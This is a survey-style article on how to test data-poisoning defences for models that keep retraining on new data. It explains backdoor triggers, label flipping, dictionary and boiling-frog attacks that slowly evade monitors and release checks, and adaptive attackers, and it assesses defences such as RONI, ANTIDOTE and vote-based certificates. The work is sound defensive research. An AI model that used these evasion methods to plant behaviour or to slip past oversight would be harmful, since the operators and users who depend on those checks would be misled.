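# Testing poisoning defences for models that are retrained and redeployed on newly collected data

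## How a model that keeps retraining can be poisoned

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, alters or removes training examples to change what a machine-learning model does. Many deployed models are vulnerable because their operators keep training them on newly collected data, much of which comes from strangers. Spam filters train on users' mail, language models train on web pages, and the coding assistant Cursor has received updates based on live use as often as every five hours.

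Few cases have been documented, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes three. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter. On the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it. In each case, the model was already in use, and the attackers prepared their examples expecting it to keep learning.

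### One turn of the cycle

A news publisher might use a model to sort headlines into sections such as Politics, Travel and Wellness. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) uses this task in its benchmark for defences. During March the publisher collects new headlines, and an editor or the contributor who sent in the headline labels each one with its section. At the end of the month the operator trains a new model on the labelled headlines, tests it on some that were held back from training, and deploys it if it gets enough of them right. Each updated model that is deployed is called a release, and the time over which new data is collected for one update, here a month, is called a collection period. In April the new release sorts the incoming headlines, which become the data for the next update.

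Industrial systems run the same loop faster. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop at Meta. The system logs every input with the model's prediction, retraining jobs start every few hours or days, and a new model replaces the old one if its error on a small held-out set is low. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) traces 3,000 such systems at Google over four months. They updated their models seven times a day on average, and about one in a hundred made more than a hundred updates a day, though only one retraining in four led to a release.

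The check before release can miss problems in the data because the held-out headlines usually come from the same month's collection as the training headlines, so a fault in one set is probably in the other too. Shankar and colleagues saw this with engineering bugs. The bug corrupts both sets, so the new model passes the check and then performs badly in service. In their example, a Facebook release has broken audio. Models retrained during the fault learn from the broken data, and performance drops again when engineers repair the audio. No attacker was involved, but someone who plants examples in the incoming data would benefit from the same weakness in the check.

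### Where the attacker gets in, and what for

The easiest way to poison the model is to contribute data. An attacker can submit headlines, or post pages where a web crawler will find them, and can pose as many users at once. If contributors choose the labels, the attacker can file an ordinary travel story under Wellness, which researchers call label flipping. If editors choose the labels, the attacker has to write headlines that mislead the model even when correctly labelled, which is called a clean-label attack. An attacker can also remove data. Wang and Feizi point out that an attacker might block someone's upload and put it back later. Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, identify the weak point as the buffer, where new data is stored until the next retraining.

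An attacker who can tamper with the training procedure has far more power. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call this model poisoning and treat it separately in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. The defences discussed here assume that the operator controls training and the attacker controls only some of the data.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attack aims to make the classifier worse on headlines of every kind, perhaps until the publisher gives up on it. Such attacks are comparatively easy to notice. NIST observes that they usually show up in ordinary performance figures, and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) makes a similar point about customers who outsource training and test the finished model before accepting it.

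In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause particular wrong predictions. For example, a company might want a news classifier to put one story about its product recall in the Wellness section, where fewer people will look for it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) notes that this takes less control over the training data than an attack on overall accuracy. Average accuracy also barely changes when one headline among thousands is put in a different section.

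A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker plants headlines that contain an odd phrase, all labelled Wellness, and the model learns to connect the phrase with the label. It then assigns Wellness to any headline with the phrase and classifies other headlines correctly. The attacker must be able to influence both the training data and the later inputs. Testing on held-out headlines without the phrase does not reveal the backdoor. If a few planted headlines get into the held-out set, the test is even more misleading, because the model reproduces their false labels and those answers count as correct.

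### Four ways to update, and how long an old example lasts

Suppose an operator collects about 3,000 headlines every month, and 30 of the headlines collected in March are planted. The number of releases those 30 can affect depends on how the operator updates the model.

**Retraining on all past data.** The operator discards the old model and trains a new one on everything collected so far. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) describes this approach as common, though it needs more compute as datasets grow. The planted headlines stay in the training data for every later release unless somebody finds and deletes them. Their share shrinks from 1% of March's data to less than 0.1% of a full year's. This dilution should help against general damage, but it may do much less against a backdoor, because honest headlines rarely contain the trigger and so rarely contradict what the model learned from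 the planted ones.

**Retraining on a recent window.** The operator trains from scratch on recent data, such as the last six months. The March headlines enter six releases and then drop out, which *Online Learning With Adaptive Rebalancing in Nonstationary Environments* (2020) calls abrupt forgetting. Even without an attacker, a shorter window reflects current conditions better but supplies less data, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) explains. With an attacker, a shorter window also means that the planted headlines affect fewer releases but make up more of each training set. Headlines that make up 1% of the training set for one release with a one-month window would make up under 0.1% for twelve releases with a twelve-month window.

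*Look Before You Launch* (Askari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at Meta that predicts how fast a computing job will run on each type of hardware. It retrains every night on the last 30 days of completed jobs, about 750,000 records, and the operators score it on the following day. Each record therefore helps train about thirty nightly models. Its indirect influence could last longer, since the system's predictions help decide where jobs run and the measured speeds of those jobs become training data. A record's influence can also outlast the 30-day window if operators start each training run from the previous model's parameters, a practice Xin and colleagues found at Google, because the older data helped shape those parameters. To save computation, *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) proposes a routine that skips the full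 retraining and tries to erase the oldest batch from the existing model. Whether a record's influence ends when it leaves the window then depends on how well the erasure works.

**Adjusting the existing model.** The operator keeps the current model and trains it further on only the newest data. The model trains on the planted headlines once, in March, but its parameters carry their effect forward, and the training schedule doesn't show when that effect will end. It may fade as later training overwrites it. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of fading on clean data by training language models on one month of web text and then updating them on 113 further monthly crawls. Models updated only on new text forgot much of what they had learned from older months.

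Replay, which mixes older text into each update, reduced the forgetting. Combined with a suitable learning-rate schedule, it came close to matching periodic retraining from scratch with 2.6 times less computation. That saving is a strong reason to update this way. However, one of the recipes devotes half of each month's training budget to new text and spreads the rest evenly over all earlier months, so a poisoned month would come back in every later update. Experiments on clean data cannot establish how fast a planted behaviour, as opposed to ordinary knowledge, fades.

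An operator can train a new model on the latest data, keep the older models, and use the group's majority vote. In Wang and Feizi's version, each model trains on the latest *n* periods of data, and the newest *k* models vote. Headlines planted in March's data therefore enter the training data of *n* models, each of which votes in *k* releases. Because these voting periods overlap, the headlines can affect up to *n* + *k* − 1 releases. With *n* = 1 and *k* = 24, that is 24 releases, more than under most training windows, but the attacker controls only one of the 24 votes in each.

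The limit depends on retiring the oldest member. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a voting method from 2001 that instead replaces the member that performs worst on the latest data. A member with a backdoor may perform well on ordinary headlines, so it could remain indefinitely.

### What a defence does

A defence is anything the operator does to keep planted examples from changing the model's behaviour. Cinà and colleagues identify six families of defences, some of which act before the model is released and some after.

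The most direct defence is filtering, which removes suspicious examples before training. Laishram and Phoha put their filter, Curie, between the buffer and the retraining step. It groups examples with similar content, then measures how far each one is from its group when the label is included in the distance. For example, it removes a headline that reads like a travel story but is labelled Wellness. The method relies on a mismatch between content and label, which a clean-label attack need not produce. More generally, NIST notes that filters work less well against small, stealthy attacks than when the attacker controls a large share of the data.

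Robust training alters the training procedure but not the data, so that a few examples cannot change the model much. One technique is to calculate updates without the examples that the model fits worst. Another is voting among several models, because each batch of data trains only a few of them.

Checks before release range from measuring accuracy on held-out data to inspecting the finished model for signs of a backdoor. About half of the Google systems that Xin and colleagues studied had automatic checks that could block a release because of bad data or poor results. Some organisations also release models in stages. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) reports interviews in which engineers said they reviewed the figures themselves before moving a retrained model from one stage to the next.

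All of these are harder to run on data that keeps arriving, because legitimate data changes too. A name that suddenly appears in hundreds of headlines may be a trigger, or it may be a new candidate for president. Researchers call legitimate changes in the data distribution shift. Shankar and colleagues found that simple data checks raised too many false alarms, for instance on big shopping days, and their system compares each day's data with data from many earlier days to reduce them. Blocking too many updates leaves an outdated model in service, but blocking too few allows a damaged one to be deployed.

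### Trying attacks and proving a bound

There are two ways to find out whether a defence works, and the more common is to attack it. The tester chooses one or more known attacks, plants the poisoned examples in the training data, trains the defended model and measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked or triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Testers often assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system, to get closer to the worst case. Even so, a low success rate is evidence only about the attacks they tried. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, for example, designed stronger attacks that broke filtering defences.

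The alternative is a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated bound can change a given prediction. If 24 models vote on a headline's category, 20 for Travel and 4 for Wellness, an attacker who controls seven of them can at worst switch seven votes from Travel to Wellness, which leaves Travel ahead by 13 to 11. An attacker who controls eight could tie the vote. The prediction is therefore certain to survive any attack on up to seven models, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The certificate doesn't cover larger attacks, and it can hold for a wrong prediction, as it would here if the headline belonged in Politics.

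A certificate holds only for attacks within a stated bound. Most certificates limit the number of poisoned examples, often to a tenth of a per cent of the data or less. Wang and Feizi object that if a system never stops collecting data, an attacker can keep posting until the number exceeds that limit. They propose bounding the attack in time instead, by how early it starts and how long it lasts.

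The same difficulty applies to attack tests. In a test on one fixed dataset, the tester plants the poison, trains the model once and measures it once. The result describes a single model, but the publisher of the news site deploys a series of them. An attacker may start in March, add more headlines each month, and stop in June. Meanwhile the news changes, some updates fail their checks, and old data stays in the training set or leaves it, depending on how the operator updates the model. The publisher needs to know how the classifier performs from one release to the next as the attack begins, while it continues, and after it stops.

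## 2006 to 2012: the first tests on spam filters and network monitors

Some of the earliest research on data poisoning concerned security software, which has to keep learning because the attacks it looks for keep changing. In 2006 Newsome, Karp and Song published *Paragraph*, a study of programs that learn to recognise internet worms. Such a program collects suspicious traffic, finds features that the worm's copies share, and turns them into a signature for blocking further copies. In one of the study's attacks, the attacker puts irrelevant features in every early copy of the worm. The program learns a signature that requires all of them, and the worm gets past it by leaving one out. The program has to gather new copies and learn again, after which the worm can drop another feature. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, note that attacks of this type can prevent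 or severely delay the learning of a good classifier even though all the training examples have correct labels.

Newsome, Karp and Song also suggested the reverse, putting features of ordinary traffic into the worm so that the program starts blocking that traffic. They did not try this on a real system. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested a similar idea on SpamBayes, an email filter with over 700,000 downloads.

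### A spam filter that retrains every week

Nelson and colleagues imagine an organisation that trains SpamBayes on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it regularly, for example weekly. The attacker can send emails to the organisation, which correctly labels them as spam before training on them.

Correct labels don't help much here, because SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose "meeting" appears in 100 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in 10 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score, before a small smoothing correction, is 0.09. If the attacker sends 101 spam emails that all contain "meeting", the score rises to 0.52. An attacker who does this for most of the words in people's ordinary mail can push that mail into the spam folder, or into a third category, "unsure".

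Nelson and colleagues tested a "dictionary attack", in which each email contains a huge list of words. They added 101 such emails, or 1%, to a training set of 10,000. When the emails contained 90,000 words common in online discussion groups, the retrained filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, which they thought would make most people stop using it. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

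The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the emails were very long. At 2% of messages, the attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. An operator could refuse to train on very long messages, but the attacker could then spread the list over a larger number of shorter ones.

The same paper describes a targeted version called the focused attack. For example, a contractor could try to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid by sending spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the rival's name and products. With 300 attack emails added to a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the target messages.

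### Testing each email before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called reject on negative impact, or RONI. Before admitting a new email to the training data, the operator trains small filters with and without it and compares their mistakes on a set of messages with known labels. If the email makes the filter noticeably worse, the operator leaves it out. In the original experiment, each small filter trained on 20 messages and classified 50 others, and the operator averaged the results over five random draws. Every dictionary email reduced the average number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two rejected all the dictionary emails and no others.

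Nelson's doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), repeated the test on a larger scale. RONI again caught every dictionary email, but it also threw out about 3% of ordinary mail. The filter trained on the remaining mail recognised 95% of legitimate mail, slightly less than before, but caught more spam.

RONI mostly failed against the focused attack. It removed only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. Even in the second case, the filter correctly classified only 21% of the targets as legitimate. The attack targets one email that has not arrived yet, and the operator's set of known messages may contain nothing like it.

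Nelson points out that RONI may reject a new kind of spam that a user has labelled correctly, if that spam looks more like the legitimate mail in the training set than like older spam. This weakness matters more for a filter in continual use, because the operator retrains it to learn about new spam. RONI also takes a lot of computation, since the operator must train several filters for each incoming message.

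The experiments could not show how large this problem would be over time, because they did not simulate the weekly retraining assumed in the study. Nelson and colleagues took messages from a public collection of 92,189 emails and split them at random into training and test sets, ignoring their order of arrival. They then added the attack and trained the filter once.

### Boiling the frog

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a network monitor that operators retrain every week. The monitor measures traffic volume on the links of a large network and raises an alarm when it detects signs of a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a victim with traffic. Nelson's dissertation describes the experiments in detail.

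The monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns in how traffic on different links rises and falls together. On Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes, four patterns accounted for most of the variation. The monitor subtracts these patterns from the current traffic and raises an alarm if too much is left over. Because normal traffic changes, the operator recalculates the patterns each week from the previous week's data.

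An attacker who plans to flood a route can first send extra traffic, called chaff, along it. The chaff comes in uneven bursts, so traffic on the route varies more than usual. PCA finds the directions in which the data varies most, so the retrained monitor treats large swings on that route as normal. The flood then leaves little unexplained traffic to set off the alarm.

Nelson first reports a test with a single week of poisoning. The monitor was trained on one week of real Abilene traffic, then tested on simulated floods on each of 144 routes during the following week. Without poisoning, it missed 3.67% of the floods. Chaff that increased average traffic on the affected links by 10% raised the miss rate to 28%, even though the attacker could see only the traffic where the chaff entered the network. A hypothetical attacker who could see all traffic, including future traffic, and add chaff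 anywhere raised it to 38%. To make the monitor miss half the floods, the attacker would have to increase traffic by about 18% all at once, which an operator might well notice.

The boiling frog attack spreads the increase over several weeks. It is named after the folk tale that a frog will stay in a pot of water that heats slowly enough. The operator trains the first monitor on a week of clean data. The attacker adds a little chaff in the second week and more each week after that. At the end of every week, the current monitor scans the new traffic and discards whatever looks abnormal, and the operator trains the next monitor on the rest.

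The researchers compared four schedules, in which average traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. They tested each against the ordinary monitor and ANTIDOTE, a version they designed to resist poisoning. The table gives the share of floods each monitor missed, according to Nelson.

| Weekly growth | Ordinary monitor | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises slowly over many weeks | Below 20% after ten weeks |
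| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks | Below 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls |

The weekly scan did little to protect the ordinary monitor. It discarded only about 5% of the chaff on the three slower schedules. On the fastest, it discarded much more at first, but after about a month the monitor had learned from so much chaff that the scan's rejection rate fell to about 5% there too.

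### Why a weekly comparison fails

The scan fails because each week that passes becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose an operator rejects any week in which traffic on a route is more than 10% above the last accepted week. An attacker who raises traffic by 5% each week never breaks the rule. After ten weeks traffic is 63% above its original level, and after twenty it is more than two and a half times the original level.

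Comparing each week with a fixed, clean week would catch this attacker in the second week, but it would also reject a route whose traffic had legitimately grown by more than 10% since the clean week. Comparing each week with several past weeks is a compromise, because the attacker needs longer to fill the comparison data with chaff.

The problem also affects systems other than traffic monitors. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar attack on systems in which computers estimate how far apart they are on a network. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) later examined poisoning of neural networks that monitor industrial equipment for attacks.

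ANTIDOTE keeps the weekly retraining but changes how the monitor learns from each week's data. Ordinary PCA measures variation by the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate. ANTIDOTE uses the median distance from the median, which an attacker cannot push arbitrarily far without controlling about half the data. It also uses medians to set its alarm threshold. Bursts of chaff therefore have less influence on the monitor's model of normal traffic, and the next scan is more likely to discard them. The two faster schedules eventually lost ground because ANTIDOTE discarded more and more of the chaff as the amount grew.

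ANTIDOTE discarded only about 9% of the chaff from the slower schedules, and the share of missed floods was still rising slowly late in the test, although it seemed to be levelling off. If the test had stopped after three or four weeks, the fast schedules would have looked like the main danger, so the length of the test affects which attack appears strongest.

One reason to be cautious about ANTIDOTE's results is that the multi-week experiments used simulated traffic with no long-term change. The researchers had six months of real Abilene data, but it changed so much that the ordinary monitor often performed badly from one week to the next even without an attack. Nelson argues that steady traffic is the ideal case for PCA, so an attack that works there should also work in practice. That is a fair argument about the attack, but it doesn't apply to the defence. The hard part of the defence's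 job is telling slow poisoning apart from slow, legitimate change, and the experiments didn't test whether ANTIDOTE could do that.

The other is that nobody had designed an attack specifically for ANTIDOTE. The all-seeing attacker, the most effective against ordinary PCA, was the least effective against ANTIDOTE, because the researchers had optimised that attacker's chaff for PCA. Nelson leaves open whether some other strategy would work better against ANTIDOTE.

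### How far an attacker can drag the centre

Researchers can calculate the worst case for a simpler detector. It takes the average of a stored set of recent examples as the centre of normal behaviour and accepts anything within a fixed distance *r* of that centre. Accepted examples join the stored set, so the centre moves. An attacker who wants the detector to accept something far outside the boundary can move the centre towards it by repeatedly submitting examples just inside the boundary on that side. Kloft and Laskov analysed this attack in a 2010 study, which *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) lists among the few earlier works on poisoning.

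The result depends heavily on whether the detector discards old examples. If it keeps every example, each new one counts for less than the one before. An attacker who adds *i* malicious examples to *n* clean ones can move the centre by about *r* × ln(1 + *i*/*n*), where *r* is the detector's radius. With 1,000 clean examples, moving the centre by one radius takes about 1,700 malicious ones, and moving it by three takes about 19,000. But a detector that keeps every example also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data.

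Kloft and Laskov therefore studied a detector that holds a fixed number of examples and drops one whenever it accepts another. If it drops one at random, each malicious example moves the centre by *r*/*n* on average, however long the attack has lasted, so moving the centre three radii takes only about 3,000 malicious examples. Dropping old examples helps the detector adapt to legitimate changes in the data, but it also means a long attack needs far fewer malicious examples.

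These figures assume that no honest data arrives during the attack. If honest examples keep coming, they pull the centre back, and the pull gets stronger the further it has moved. Let *p* be the attacker's share of the new examples. At each update the attacker pushes the centre forward by *pr*/*n* on average. Once the centre is a distance *D* from where it started, honest examples pull it back by (1 − *p*)*D*/*n*. The two cancel out when

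*D* = *r* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With this detector, unlike the ordinary network monitor, the centre cannot move past this point on average, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the new data can move the centre by about a twentieth of the radius. With 20% the limit is a quarter of the radius, and with half it is the whole radius.

The bound assumes a strong attacker, who always knows where the centre is and can place each example exactly on the boundary. Its other assumptions favour the operator. Honest data must stay centred on the same spot, with no distribution shift. The detector must also keep accepting honest examples, but once the centre has moved, some of them may fall outside the boundary and no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also consider an operator who intervenes when too many honest examples are rejected. Most importantly, somebody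 has to keep the attacker's share at *p*. That may be possible on a company network, but it is much harder on a website where one person can open a thousand accounts.

### From weekly traffic to fixed images

The boiling frog experiments modelled the passage of time, added poison on a schedule, and updated the model repeatedly, with each model helping to choose the next one's training data. Many later tests on images did none of this, even when they were meant for a system that retrains. Laishram and Phoha, for example, meant Curie for a classifier that retrains periodically, but they tested it without a retraining loop, on a fixed set of 2,500 images of handwritten zeros and ones to which they added between 25 and 125 poisoned examples.

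Fixed image sets later made defences easier to compare. This had been almost impossible with the early studies, which measured effort and damage in different ways. Nelson and colleagues measured the attacker's effort in emails and the damage in lost legitimate mail. The ANTIDOTE experiments measured effort in extra traffic and damage in missed floods, partly on simulated data, and Kloft and Laskov measured damage as a distance. Nobody could tell from these numbers whether RONI or ANTIDOTE was the better defence, or whether RONI would have withstood a dictionary attack that started with a few words and added more every week.

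## 2017 to 2022: fixed datasets, data streams and tests in time order

After 2017, most research on poisoning concerned neural networks that classify images, and most experiments used a fixed dataset. A smaller group studied attackers who poison a model while it learns from a stream of examples. Other researchers, who weren't studying poisoning, worked out how to test a classifier on data newer than its training data. All three lines of research matter to an operator who retrains every month, but the groups mostly worked separately.

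### How much the test conditions matter

Several published attacks on image classifiers looked very effective, but their inventors had tested them under different conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated four of them under roughly the original conditions, then changed one condition at a time.

In all four attacks, the attacker alters some training images but leaves their labels correct. Feature collision and convex polytope are meant to make the model misclassify one particular image. The clean-label backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor are meant to make it misclassify any image that carries a small patch. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories with 50,000 training images.

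| Conditions | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Common training method, with randomly flipped and cropped images | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Widely used network (ResNet-18) | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Fainter changes to the images | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network the attacker has not seen | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

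Two of the figures stay the same because the original tests already met the condition. The convex polytope test used ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor test used an unseen network. Much of the other attacks' success depended on choices a real operator would be unlikely to make, such as using an unusual network or training without flips and crops. Some supposedly subtle changes were also easy to see, and feature collision made one cat photo unrecognisable.

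Schwarzschild and colleagues then set common conditions. No pixel may change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, a backdoor patch may cover at most 5 by 5 pixels, and every attack has the same randomly chosen targets. In one version, the operator takes a network trained on other, clean images and trains only its last layer on 2,500 new images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other, the operator trains a network from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

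Five of the six attacks tested succeeded less than 3% of the time against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The sixth, Witches' Brew, succeeded 26% of the time. In the last-layer test, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the network and 8.5% when the attacker didn't. The ranking of attacks also changed with the dataset, so a tester can't rely on a single "strongest attack".

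Poisoning can still be harmful despite these low figures. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) points out that the attacks still work in many settings and that attackers may develop better ones. The low figures can also mislead anyone testing a defence. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time with the defence switched on, the defence may have done nothing, because the attack may succeed only 2% of the time without it.

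Researchers usually state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning 1% depends on the size of the training set. The convex polytope attack succeeded every time with 5 poisoned images among 500, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. The clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92% over the same increase in size. If an operator retrains on all past data, the training set grows with every release, so an attacker who always supplies 1% of it may become more or less dangerous, depending on the attack.

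The same researchers also estimated how much of a dataset an attacker could realistically control. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14. In a dataset with 1,000 categories, an attacker who controlled 10% of one category would control 0.01% of the whole, far less than most experiments allow. That figure assumes that the attacker poisons only one category.

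### Splitting the data and taking a vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved a bound, so they did not have to choose an attack to test against. Their defence divides the training data into *k* groups, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every prediction. Since each example belongs to one group, adding or deleting an example can change at most one vote.

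The operator assigns examples to groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the content of an example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. The rule must depend only on the example itself. If the operator instead assigned headlines to groups in turn as they arrived, deleting one headline would move all the later ones to different groups and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, because otherwise a model's vote could change even though its data had not. The operator therefore sorts each group and fixes the random numbers used in training.

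Suppose 11 models vote on a headline: 7 for Travel, 3 for Wellness and 1 for Politics. Ties go to whichever category comes first in the alphabet. Two planted headlines can at worst turn two Travel votes into Wellness votes, which makes it 5 to 5, and Travel wins the tie. A third could make it 4 to 6. The certificate is therefore two added or deleted headlines. In general, if the winner has *n*₁ votes and a rival has *n*₂, the number of changes the prediction is certain to survive is

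(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down,

where *t* is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would not. The operator works this out for every rival and keeps the smallest answer. With the votes for Travel and Wellness swapped, Travel would win a tie and the certificate would drop to one. Editing an existing headline counts as two changes, because the edited version may belong to a different group from the original.

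Levine and Feizi measured how many changes the defence could withstand while still guaranteeing correct answers on half the test images. They let the attacker use the full budget against each test image separately, which favours the attacker. MNIST, in the table, has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of a typical single model | Accuracy of the vote without an attack | Changes withstood on half the test images |
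|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |

With more models, an attacker has to overturn more votes, but each model learns from less data and makes more mistakes. The trade-off is worthwhile on digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples, but on photos the vote is much less accurate than a single model. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached about 95% accuracy in Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, against 70% for the 50-model vote.

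A second version of the defence does much better on photos, withstanding 392 changed labels with 89% accuracy. It lets every model learn from all the images without their labels, so it assumes the attacker can alter only labels. That might suit a publisher whose own staff write the headlines, but it doesn't suit one that collects them from strangers.

### Why a count of examples is a weak limit

Nine changes in 50,000 is less than 0.02% of the data. That might be a reasonable limit for a fixed dataset, but Wang and Feizi's objection applies if the publisher keeps collecting data, because an attacker who posts one headline a month exceeds the limit in the tenth month.

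Adding models as the data grows doesn't solve this. Say each model needs *m* examples to be reasonably accurate, so *k* models use *km* examples altogether. The certificate can never exceed *k*/2, because by then the attacker controls half the votes. The largest share of poisoned data that the vote can be certain to survive is therefore

(*k*/2) / (*km*) = 1/(2*m*).

With 1,000 examples per model, as in the 50-model test on CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.05% of the data, however much the operator collects. An attacker who contributes one example in every thousand exceeds it.

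*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on what any defence can achieve against a given number of poisoned examples. If the conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible when used with the most data-efficient learning method available, so a better voting scheme may not help much. That is a reason to limit something other than the number of posts, as Wang and Feizi did in 2023 with temporal aggregation, which takes a vote among models from different periods.

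### Attacks that depend on the order of the data

Deep Partition Aggregation deliberately ignores the order in which examples arrive, but that order matters a great deal for a model that is updated after every example. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studied simple classifiers of this kind on streams of 400 examples, with tasks such as detecting spam and telling handwritten 1s from 7s.

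Wang and Chaudhuri assumed an attacker who knows the entire stream in advance, including its order, as well as the training method and any defences. The attacker can change a limited number of examples, as long as the new values stay within the normal range. They considered both an attacker who wants the final model to be as bad as possible and one who wants to do the most total damage across every version of the model along the way.

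The best time to attack depended on the attacker's goal and on the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. When the rate stayed constant or shrank slowly, attackers who cared only about the final model usually did best by altering examples near the end, when few clean examples were left to undo the damage. Those who wanted damage throughout tended to start early. When the rate shrank quickly, the early examples had most of the influence, so both kinds of attacker concentrated on them. Attacks that exploited the order of the examples generally did more damage than attacks that ignored it or only flipped labels.

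Scoring only the last release measures a different threat from scoring every release. Wang and Chaudhuri found the final model easier to damage than the whole series, and models with a quickly shrinking learning rate easier to damage than the others. They suspect that both happen because the model depends heavily on a small number of examples. They suggest averaging many recent versions of the model, which should spread the influence more evenly, but they did not test this. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) later examined four standard defences in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*. They found that the outcome against a weaker and more realistic attacker depended on how easy the underlying task was to learn.

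No real attacker knows the whole stream in advance. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) asked how much this limits an attack. Their attacker is adaptive, meaning that it observes the model as it is updated and chooses the next poisoned examples accordingly. It sees each example before the model is trained on it and may alter it. It knows the current model and how it updates, but not what data will arrive next.

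Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a cost at each step:

cost = *λ* × (distance of the model from what the attacker wants) + (size of the alteration).

The number *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to the result relative to the effort. The attacker tries to keep the total low over the whole attack, with later steps counting slightly less. The attacker uses past data to predict what is coming, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, then replans with the new information.

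In a small test, a model tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers, at −1 and +1, and the attacker wanted it to settle on −3 and +3. An attacker who did nothing had a total loss of 3,643 over 500 steps. A greedy attacker, who minimised the loss at each step separately, did little better at 3,372. The planning attacker's loss was 1,265, less than 1% above the 1,256 of a hypothetical attacker who knew all the future data in advance.

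The greedy attacker failed because each small alteration was too weak to pull the model away from the honest data. The planner made large alterations at first to move the model to the target, then small ones to hold it there. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real datasets. In several of those tests, the planner had done worse overall after about 50 steps than an attacker who did nothing, and only later did better. A short test would have been misleading, as in the boiling frog experiments.

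The attacker's planning was near-perfect partly because every example was drawn at random from the same unchanging source, so the past was a good guide to the future. Real news changes, which should make planning harder. The attacker could also alter any example in the stream, whereas someone posting headlines to a website usually can't edit other people's. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on attackers not knowing what comes next. Guarantees against attackers who watch each update first appeared in 2025.

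### Preparing the model for a later batch

An operator who monitors a model's accuracy can stop training when it starts to fall. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to get around this. Over many updates, the attacker alters the data in ways that leave accuracy almost normal but make the model unusually sensitive to one later batch. A single update on that batch then damages the model before the operator can step in.

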